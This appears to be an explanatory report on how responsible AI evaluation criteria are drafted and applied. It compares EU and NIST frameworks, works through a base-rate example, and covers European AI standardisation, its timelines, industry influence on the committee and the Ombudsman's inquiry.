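# Responsible AI evaluation criteria: how they are drafted, who contributes, and why systems that meet them can fail in use

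## What responsible AI criteria are and what it means for them to fail

Responsible AI, which many writers also call trustworthy AI, is the practice of building and using artificial intelligence so that it meets stated ethical, legal and technical requirements. Responsible AI criteria are the tests that a hospital, bank, auditor or regulator uses to judge whether a system is safe, fair, transparent and accountable enough to use. The decision to use a system usually involves a provider, which supplies it, and a deployer, which uses it. The provider tends to know more about how the system works, while the deployer tends to know more about the people it will affect.

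Responsible AI criteria are set out in frameworks, a loose term for documents that give principles, criteria or procedures for judging AI systems or the organisations that run them. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of AI ethics frameworks since 2016 at more than 80, and much the same values recur in them: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and some form of benefit to humanity. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from RAi UK, which convenes British academic work on responsible AI, reports broad consensus on principles but persistent trouble applying them in daily practice, especially in regulated fields such as healthcare and law.

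### From a principle to evidence

A principle is a general value, such as fairness or safety, and it comes without a test. A criterion is a requirement specific enough that evidence can show whether a system meets it. To get from one to the other, somebody has to pick an indicator (the quantity or observation that will serve as evidence) and a threshold (the value of the indicator at which the system passes). Take accuracy as the principle, and an invented system that reads chest scans and flags the ones a radiologist should check again for a rare disease:

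- Principle: the system should be accurate.
- Criterion: it must find most of the patients who have the disease, in the hospital that will use it.
- Indicator: the share of patients with the disease whose scans it flags.
- Threshold: 90%.
- Evidence: the result of a test on 1,000 scans from that hospital, with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed by other means.

Every line after the first contains a choice that the principle does not settle. Someone equally committed to accuracy could have chosen the share of healthy patients whom the system does not flag, a threshold of 99%, or a cheaper set of scans from another country. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves both the metrics and their threshold values to human judgment. RAi UK similarly holds that people still have to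 connect principles to measurable factors case by case.

The chain also has to start from a stated use. NIST uses an international standard's definition of validation, which is confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use". The scan reader has a clear intended use, but the large language models behind chatbots do not. RAi UK point out that assessors of older machine learning systems could work from an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should run safely and effectively, while general-purpose models have a vast and unpredictable range of uses. A deployer can partly address this by narrowing the task. For example, a city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits can test it on those questions.

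Some principles are much easier to measure than others. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 63 publications and found that fairness had the most quantitative measures. For the other principles, they could mostly offer only starting points. It is very hard to fail a system on a principle that has no indicator, even though that principle may matter just as much.

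### Two lists of principles

Two lists have shaped much of the later work. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which a High-Level Expert Group wrote after a public consultation on its draft, lists seven requirements that a system should meet to be considered trustworthy. The US list, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), has seven characteristics and was developed through workshops and public comment. The lists are the same length by coincidence, and their items do not correspond one to one.

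| European Commission, 2019 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent (in part); explainable and interpretable |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent (in part) |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
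| Human agency and oversight | No separate characteristic |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic |

The two lists largely overlap. Both cover whether the system works, whether it is safe and secure, how it handles personal data, whom it treats worse, what outsiders can find out about it, and who is accountable for the results, but neither includes a number for any of these.

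The European and NIST lists differ most in how they treat whether a system works at all. The European list includes accuracy within one requirement, alongside resilience, security and a fallback plan. NIST makes "valid and reliable" a separate characteristic, calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and draws it as the base on which the others rest. By NIST's account, a system that reads medical scans but misses the disease is not trustworthy, however good its privacy controls are. The European list does not order its seven requirements this way, although a reader could fairly argue that failing any one of them should be enough to make a system untrustworthy.

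Only the European list gives human control and the wider effects on society their own headings. NIST does mention human intervention for cases where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors, and it counts sustainability among the core concepts of responsible AI. But a team that works through NIST's seven characteristics one by one will not find either as a separate item.

Definitions of transparency also differ. The European Commission's summary defines it as being able to trace what a system did, explaining its decisions in a way that suits the listener, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. NIST distinguishes transparency, which concerns what happened in the system, from explainability, which concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. A log of every decision would satisfy NIST's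 definition of transparency but do little for explainability or interpretability.

The European list also says that systems "should meet" its items, whereas NIST expects trade-offs, for instance between privacy and accuracy where data are sparse, and writes that all the characteristics rarely apply in every setting. On this view, measurement can reveal a trade-off without settling it. This approach is more realistic, but it also gives organisations more room to trade away whatever is inconvenient, which may be why NIST adds that the resolution should be transparent and justifiable.

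The American list may soon change. NIST is revising the framework, and the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Diversity and the environment both appear in the European list's headings, so these removals would make the two lists less alike.

### What each kind of document judges

Responsible AI frameworks do not all cover the same things, though people speak of "following a framework" as if they did. A good result under one may provide no information about what another covers.

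Ethical guidelines, such as the European ones of 2019, describe what a good system would be like but usually don't set criteria for judging one. Critics whose work Papademas and colleagues review have called such guidelines "toothless" for this reason. An assessment list goes further by asking questions of the people who build or use a particular system. The European expert group tested such a list with volunteers in 2019 and released the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. The European Commission describes it as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. ALTAI therefore examines the system itself, but relies on the judgment of the people with the most reason to favor it.

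A risk management framework covers how an organisation finds and handles risks. NIST's voluntary framework divides this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies across the whole organisation, while teams can carry out the other three for a single system.

Management-system standards also set requirements for the organisation, but more formally. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which McCormack and Bendechache describe as a high-level specification for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The provider of the scan reader could have all of these in order and still sell a product that misses half the cases. Ideally the reviews would catch this, but certification of the management system does not measure how well the product performs.

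Under product law, which covers what a provider puts on the market, a failure has legal consequences. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on high-risk ones. According to McCormack and Bendechache, providers of high-risk systems must document the metrics and thresholds they use for accuracy and robustness, the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, and why the metrics suit the system. The Act thus requires providers to choose and justify their own metrics and thresholds, but does not set the values.

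Much of the detail is to come from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard came out only in October 2026. It deals with quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so even under product law the first finished standard applies to the organisation. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate.

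### True and false flags

Many of the systems that raise these questions flag some cases and leave the rest. A true positive is a flagged case that has the property the system is meant to detect, and a false positive is a flagged case that lacks it. A false negative is an unflagged case that has the property, and a true negative is an unflagged case that lacks it.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have the rare disease. This 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases that truly have the property. Suppose also that the scan reader flags 90% of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not (its false positive rate).

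| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system meets its threshold, since it finds 18 of 20 patients. Yet of its 116 flags only 18 are correct, or 15.5%. More than five flags in six point at a healthy person. Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the precision, or positive predictive value. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, it is

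*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The share of correct flags is low here mainly because few of the hospital's patients have the disease. If the same system were used in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of its flags would be correct. If a provider tested it on a collection of scans that was half sick and half healthy, as it might for convenience, the share would be 90%. All three figures are accurate, but only the one for the first hospital describes what its radiologists will see.

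Overall accuracy, the share of all cases the system gets right, is even less helpful. The scan reader is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right in 980.

NIST gives false positive and false negative rates as examples of accuracy measures and asks for test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. The representative test set protects the deployer, because neither error rate includes the base rate. A provider can report both rates correctly and still leave the hospital with no idea how many of its flags will be wrong. Whether 15.5% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A second look at a scan takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time, while a fraud investigation can leave a family without its income for months, so the same table would justify the scan review but hardly the investigation.

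### Four things that people call failure

When someone reports that responsible AI "failed", the complaint may be any of four, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a system fails even though the organisation followed its framework. For example, the scan reader may pass its test but lose sensitivity when the hospital buys new scanners whose images look slightly different. Engineers call this distribution shift, which means that the data in use differ from the data on which the provider built or tested the system. Careful work before launch may not reveal it, which is a reason to run trials in real conditions and monitor the system afterwards. It also matters a good deal when people find the problem. Amsterdam dropped a model for screening welfare applications after a live pilot, and one can say that the pilot worked as a safeguard even though the system failed.

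In other cases the indicators measured the wrong thing. If the "confirmed" diagnoses in the scan reader's test came from earlier radiologists' written reports, the test would measure agreement with those radiologists, and a system that repeated their mistakes would score well. Such a test lacks construct validity, the degree to which an indicator measures the concept it is said to measure. Fairness indicators can have the same problem. NIST observes that a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, or may worsen existing disparities. Applying such a framework more diligently does not help, because its indicators still measure the wrong thing.

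A framework can also go unapplied or unenforced. Its criteria may be sound, but nobody runs the tests, or nobody acts on the results. RAi UK report that compliance audits are costly, that smaller organisations often lack the expertise for them, and that many AI professionals see governance as an unwelcome burden. They also warn of box-ticking, where the forms are completed without anyone really checking the system, which is harder to classify. These problems seem to be mostly not the fault of the criteria, but criteria are defective if the people meant to use them cannot afford to.

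The last complaint is that the framework contained no test of whether the system worked. The hospital could check the scan reader for equal treatment of men and women, secure the patient data, publish an explanation of the method and name a responsible manager, even if the system flagged scans at random. A random system would do rather well on equal treatment. NIST lists "inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced, and transparent systems" among the undesirable ones. The available tools do not obviously guard against this problem. Papademas and colleagues counted 938 entries in the catalogue of trustworthy AI tools kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, as of July 2025. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Robustness comes closest to the question of whether a system works, but a robust system can still be useless.

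One case may fit several of these descriptions, and people who know it well may disagree about which fits best. For example, a deployer who skipped the monitoring step will tend to say that they followed the framework but conditions changed.

Nobody can tell from the known cases how often each kind of failure happens, because there is no total number of systems to compare them with. RAi UK find that the field has no robust process for capturing, tracking and learning from AI failures. What the public knows comes mostly from journalists who obtained documents, auditors with a mandate to investigate, and researchers who had access to data. They choose cases because there was visible harm, public money was involved, or someone was willing to share a dataset. They seldom investigate systems that work well, or bad ones inside private companies that refuse access. If public welfare systems make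 up a large part of the record, that may only be because public bodies have to answer requests for documents. The cases are still good evidence of how failures come about.

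## Choosing a drafting procedure

The procedure for drafting a responsible AI framework affects how long the work takes, who gets a say, how precise the result is and whether it has legal force. A government can appoint a group of experts to write the framework, a public agency can write it and invite comments, or standards bodies can draft a formal technical standard, which in Europe can carry legal weight. The EU appointed experts for its 2019 guidelines and now relies on formal standards for the AI Act, while NIST, a public agency, wrote its risk management framework itself.

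### An appointed expert group: the EU guidelines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the group's work in detail. Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission. The Commission wanted a first draft of the ethics guidelines within six months and a revised version three months later, as well as a second report on policy and investment. Another Commission expert group, with only nine members, also had nine months.

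The members met in person nine times. They first had to find a common vocabulary, since computer scientists and ethicists use words like "bias" differently. On 18 December 2018 they published a draft and opened it to online comments for six weeks. More than 500 people responded, and representatives of the member states added their views in January. The group finished the text in March 2019, and the guidelines came out on 8 April with a summary of the comments and how the group had dealt with them.

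Some comments changed the text. Several people had asked what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. Others complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, so a small legal task force rewrote it to make "lawful" and "ethical" separate conditions of trustworthy AI. The consultation was less useful where commenters disagreed. Some found the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic, and the group itself was divided in the same way.

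The group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Nobody did, but the guidelines state on their first page that members do not necessarily agree with everything in them.

The guidelines go from four broad principles to the seven requirements and then to a list of questions for people who build or use AI. The group doubted that the questions were ready. It had planned to try them on a few real uses before publishing them but ran out of time, so it persuaded the Commission to run a pilot from June to December 2019. AI HLEG's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) records fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, two public questionnaires and an open call for examples of good practice. AI HLEG counted more than 350 participants. The revised list, ALTAI, appeared about 25 months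 after the group first met.

The pilot is probably the part of this procedure most worth copying. People who comment on a draft can say whether a question seems sensible, but a team that tries to answer it for a real system may find that the data is missing or that two departments give different answers.

### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, criticised the guidelines as soon as they appeared. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, though he also called them the best in the world on the subject.

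His main example was the loss of the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. They held workshops and came up with several, including autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger said industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, also said that industry had pushed for the deletion, and named the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, who declined to comment.

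A red line is an unusually precise criterion, so when the group dropped the red lines, it removed the part of the text that a system could most clearly fail. Evaluators can fairly easily establish whether a system identifies people by their faces, for example, but establishing whether it respects human autonomy is much harder.

Smuha replies that the consensus rule prevented any one set of members from imposing its views, and that every member signed, including Metzinger. This is true, but a consensus rule also makes it easier to keep something out of a text than to put it in. The group could have voted on the red lines as a last resort, but probably did not because the deadline was close and it had 52 signatures to collect.

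A better reply is that the guidelines are firmer than Metzinger suggested. He told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable principles remained, but the section on trade-offs describes some rights as absolute, with human dignity as the example. It also says that a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Smuha points out that covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons remain in the text as "critical concerns". However, the guidelines no longer specify which systems violate an absolute right. The red lines would have done so for at least a few uses.

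People also disagreed about whether the text was vague. Klöver and Fanta, whose article is mostly critical, found it "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes, citing, for instance, the request that developers assess the effect on fundamental rights before they build anything. Both views seem right, because the text is specific about which questions to ask but much less specific about which answers should stop a project.

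Industry was not behind every deletion. An early version had a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of people. Klöver and Fanta write that two academic members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section stayed, and that only a footnote survived. Smuha writes that the group argued about this until the last hour of its last meeting, and that members' positions often did not match their backgrounds.

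Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) argue in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* that the vagueness had a purpose. They treat "trustworthy AI" as an empty signifier, a term whose meaning stays open so that groups with different aims can all support it. They argue that this openness made an agreement possible, but that the agreement favoured industry over ethics.

Metzinger also accused companies more broadly of "ethics washing", by which he meant, Times Higher Education reported, that they cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. Later events count partly against this. In June 2019 the same expert group asked the EU to consider binding rules, including mandatory traceability for systems that significantly affect people's lives. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some forms of social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. The guidelines evidently did not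 prevent a law, though nobody can know whether they delayed it.

Another weakness of an appointed group is that whoever appointed it can ignore it. The Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background), two members of the group, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the group had no direct input into the paper and learned of it from the press. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

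### Drafting by a public agency: NIST

The US Congress told NIST to write a risk management framework for AI. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives the sequence:

- July 2021: a request for information, which asked the public what the framework should cover.
- October 2021: a first workshop, with a summary of the responses.
- December 2021: a concept paper for comment.
- March 2022: a first full draft for comment, and a second workshop.
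- October 2022: a third workshop, on the second draft.
- 26 January 2023: the finished framework.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework took 18 months to develop, twice as long as the European guidelines, and gave outsiders more chances to comment. They could respond before a draft existed, when they could still change what the document was about. MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* reports that NIST heard from more than 240 organisations.

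NIST describes the process as consensus-driven, but the agency published each version itself and did not need 52 signatures. That makes it easier to finish a coherent text, but it also lets the government order changes, as the White House did in 2025. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. An organisation that built its criteria on the 2023 version may therefore find that the original has changed for reasons unrelated to new evidence about AI.

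### Zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot that combines agency drafting with formal standards. NIST had heard complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help write them. Fixing both problems at once is hard because involving more people usually takes more time. NIST's answer is the "zero draft", a thorough preliminary text that a standards body can use as its starting point.

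For each topic, NIST first publishes an outline and collects comments. It then writes a full draft, revises it after further comments, and submits it to a standards body. People who cannot spend years on a committee can send an email or hold a listening session, and their submissions become part of the public record.

The pilot covers two topics. The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out on 30 July 2026, 16 months after the pilot's launch. It offers templates for describing datasets and models to the public, and lists the fields that a description should or could include. The templates may particularly help organisations that cannot afford to develop their own, according to the American National Standards Institute's article *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST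 took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last.

The other topic is testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST abbreviates to TEVV. This was still an outline when the documentation draft appeared. NIST's *Outline* (2025) mainly tries to define these terms. Under its definitions, the maker of a scan reader *verifies* that the product meets its specification, and a hospital *validates* that it meets the hospital's own needs. A product can pass verification but fail validation if the specification was wrong. The outline deliberately omits detailed test methods because NIST considers the field to be changing too quickly to standardise them.

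The handover limits what the early commenters can achieve. NIST plans to give the TEVV draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee proposes the draft and the international subcommittee accepts it, the usual consensus process begins, and NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor. The committee may well remove something the public asked for. It is also too early to tell whether the pilot will save time, because the 16 months come before the formal process and a good first draft would have to shorten the later stages by more than that.

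### The formal European standard

The European procedure has more stages, because its result can have legal effect:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that support a law.
2. Working groups of experts in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write a draft.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and other interested parties comment.
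4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* makes the presumption of conformity depend on a standard's citation in the Official Journal of the European Union, so publication alone gives a provider no legal benefit.

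The Commission made its first request in May 2023, but lawmakers did not adopt the AI Act until 2024. The drafters therefore began work before the law's text was final, and the Commission revised the request in 2025, which may explain some of the delay. After the committee missed its deadlines that year, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed in October on a plan to speed up the work.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out two changes intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. A standard could also skip the formal vote if its public enquiry had a positive outcome, but comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version.

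The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members objected, warning that the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Supporters answered that the existing rules allow the shortcut and that the public enquiry remains. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary.

The objection is stronger here than it would be for an ordinary standard. Engineers can ignore a flawed voluntary standard for video encoding until the next edition, but providers could follow a flawed harmonised standard on bias in the meantime and be presumed to comply with the law, even if somebody had pointed out the flaw during the enquiry. The Commission could refuse to cite such a standard, but it would have to notice the problem and accept more delay. However, without any standard, each provider has to work out for itself what the Act requires,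 and its answer might be no better than an imperfect draft.

### The first result, and the drafts still to come

The first standard to be completed, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, did not use the shortcut. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal vote closed with approval on 11 June 2026, and the standard was published that summer. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it. The standard therefore took effect about 41 months after the original request.

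CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life cycle, in any sector. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which concerns how providers of high-risk systems run their organisations. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the systems themselves, and the standards for those articles are less far along.

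Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave their status on 10 July 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In public enquiry until 20 August |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
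| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |

The drafts on bias and data are among the ones evaluators need most, because they cover what goes into a system and whom it treats worse. They were also among the furthest behind. If an enquiry opened in September, there would be very little time to publish by the end of the year, even without a formal vote.

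### How late standards delayed the law

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Following a standard is voluntary, so in principle the duties could have started without any standards in place. But companies argued that they could not prepare for requirements whose details nobody had written.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start date to the standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. It considered the amendments technical, so it did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

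SME United, which represents small businesses, supported the link to standards. Two telecommunications associations wanted a full year between the standards and the duties. Another industry group, CCIA Europe, preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around. Many citizens and civil society organisations, including BEUC, disputed the need for any delay. A floating date would also give anyone who wanted the duties to start later a reason to slow down the standards.

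The law as adopted fixed the dates at December 2027 and August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the late standards and the late arrival of national authorities among its reasons for the change. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Part of the burden of the slow procedure therefore falls on job applicants and others whom the duties should protect, and the Commission's estimate of savings for businesses does not measure that burden.

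### Speed, openness, legal force and precision

| | Expert group (EU guidelines) | Public agency (NIST framework) | European standard (EN 18286) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 months; 25 for ALTAI | 18 months | 41 months from request to citation |
| Openness | One public draft, six weeks of comments | Request for information, concept paper and two drafts | Public enquiry through national bodies |
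| Who settles the text | The members, by consensus | The agency | National bodies vote; the Commission decides on citation |
| Legal force | None | None | Presumption of conformity |
| Precision | Detailed questions, no pass marks | General outcomes, no pass marks | Formal requirements for the organisation |

The times are not strictly comparable, because a text without legal force can leave difficult points open, but speed still matters a good deal. In *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, Schlenoff (2026), who heads NIST's AI standards division, observed that no consensus standards yet existed for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Companies already use agents widely, so anyone evaluating one now must rely on general frameworks or write new criteria.

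The number of consultations is also an incomplete measure of how open a procedure is. A public enquiry in which comments wait for the next edition gives people less influence than six weeks of consultation while the authors can still change the text. The number of comments that led to changes would be more informative, but the published timelines do not include it.

So far, there is only weak evidence that the slowest drafting procedure produces the most precise criteria. EN 18286 has formal requirements, but they concern the provider's organisation, and the standards that could cover system performance in more detail are unfinished. Political disagreement explains some of the missing precision, as with the red lines, and more time in committee might resolve it. More time will not produce a reliable test where the science is not ready, which is NIST's stated reason for leaving test methods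 out of its TEVV outline.

A hospital or city that writes criteria for its own purchases can work much faster than any of these bodies, since far fewer people have to agree. It can start from ALTAI's questions, try them on two or three systems it already uses, and then set its own thresholds. It should probably decide in advance what happens if its committee cannot agree on a threshold. If everyone must consent, the committee is most likely to drop the thresholds that would have stopped a purchase.

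## Choosing who takes part

The people who draft criteria bring both interests and knowledge, and a group can have a good mix of one but not the other. Engineers from a software company and a trade union represent different interests but may have had the same training, while the company's lawyer and statistician have different training but the same employer. The argument about interests is easiest to follow in European AI standards, because outsiders have spent almost two years trying to find out who writes them.

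### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, their joint AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, made its own count for *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who listed the committee on their profiles. They added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and a few more from speaker biographies and similar pages. They found 143 people.

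| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one member each, while Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the group.

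The list of members is incomplete. The European Commission put the membership at more than 200 at the time, and CEN puts it at over 300. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership, but saw no reason to think that some groups report theirs more often than others. That seems optimistic, since consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising their committee work.

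A few national standards bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, which is better evidence because it does not depend on who uses LinkedIn. Industry had more than half the seats in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% in France and two of 89 members in Britain. These committees matter more than their size suggests, because the national bodies cast the votes on European standards.

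The European Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other participants. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledges that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Thirteen months later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by a task group of the committee. According to the reply, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply does not include the numbers or the response rate.

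Both counts could be roughly right, depending on how the consultants are classified. If everyone in the last row of the table is grouped with the academics and civil society, that side has 65 of the 143 people, and it becomes a majority if seven of the 24 consultants describe themselves as independent. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interest they are paid to represent, so outsiders cannot check which classification is right.

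### Seats, votes and time

The number of participants from a group is a poor guide to its influence. The EU pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, but they cannot vote. Staff of ANEC, the consumer organisation, explain in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC* that they can join committees and help build consensus, though with far fewer resources than industry.

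A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". An anonymous anecdote is weak evidence by itself, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described the same practice on the record.

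A few members do much of the writing. An officer in one national committee estimated that about twenty people there kept track of the work and that at most five wrote the standards. This can help a small organisation that turns up regularly. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

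Attending regularly costs money, however. The European Commission gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, and these grants have to cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the committee's documents.

Interviews with the experts support this picture. For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) attended the committee's meetings and interviewed 16 of its experts, whose experiences were quite different depending on the kind of organisation they came from. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis that builds on the interviews, Gornet (2025) reports that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to take part. Sixteen interviews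 are too few to show how common a view is in a committee of several hundred, but they are good evidence of how the work is done.

The interviewees, whatever their employer, also agreed that too few experts were working on AI standards. This complicates the case against industry, because a cap on corporate members would make the shortage worse unless somebody paid for replacements.

### Whether an industry majority is a problem

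The European Commission defends the majority as a "functional feature" of technical standards, arguing that writing them requires highly technical people and that companies are their main users. It also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

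This is a good reason to include industry, but it doesn't justify giving industry most of the seats. Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked for the publication of members' affiliations and for consultants to name their clients. A company's engineer could make both disclosures and still take part.

Who has the majority matters more because the questions are not purely technical. Someone has to decide how much bias a hiring system may have, for example, and engineers can't get the answer from their training. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that lawmakers expect standards to clarify the AI Act's essential requirements, but that the standards are unlikely to resolve the legal and political questions those requirements raise.

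The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, shows how the choice of drafters can affect a definition. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US companies pushed to use the standard for the AI Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also the editor for the European work on it.

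The trouble was that "risk" means risk to the organisation in ISO/IEC 42001, but risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights in the Act. The same expert said that the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged it in the international committee, where industry is even more dominant.

The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the European committee went through it line by line, keeping the suitable parts and replacing the rest. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. The companies did not get their preferred text, even though they probably had the most people on the committee. But this outcome took the Commission's intervention and a law with its own definition of risk, neither of which a voluntary framework has.

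### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. Officials had written that the Commission was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

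The European Commission answered in February 2026 that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials followed the committee as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. It could say little about membership, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the public's right to see finished standards does not extend to them.

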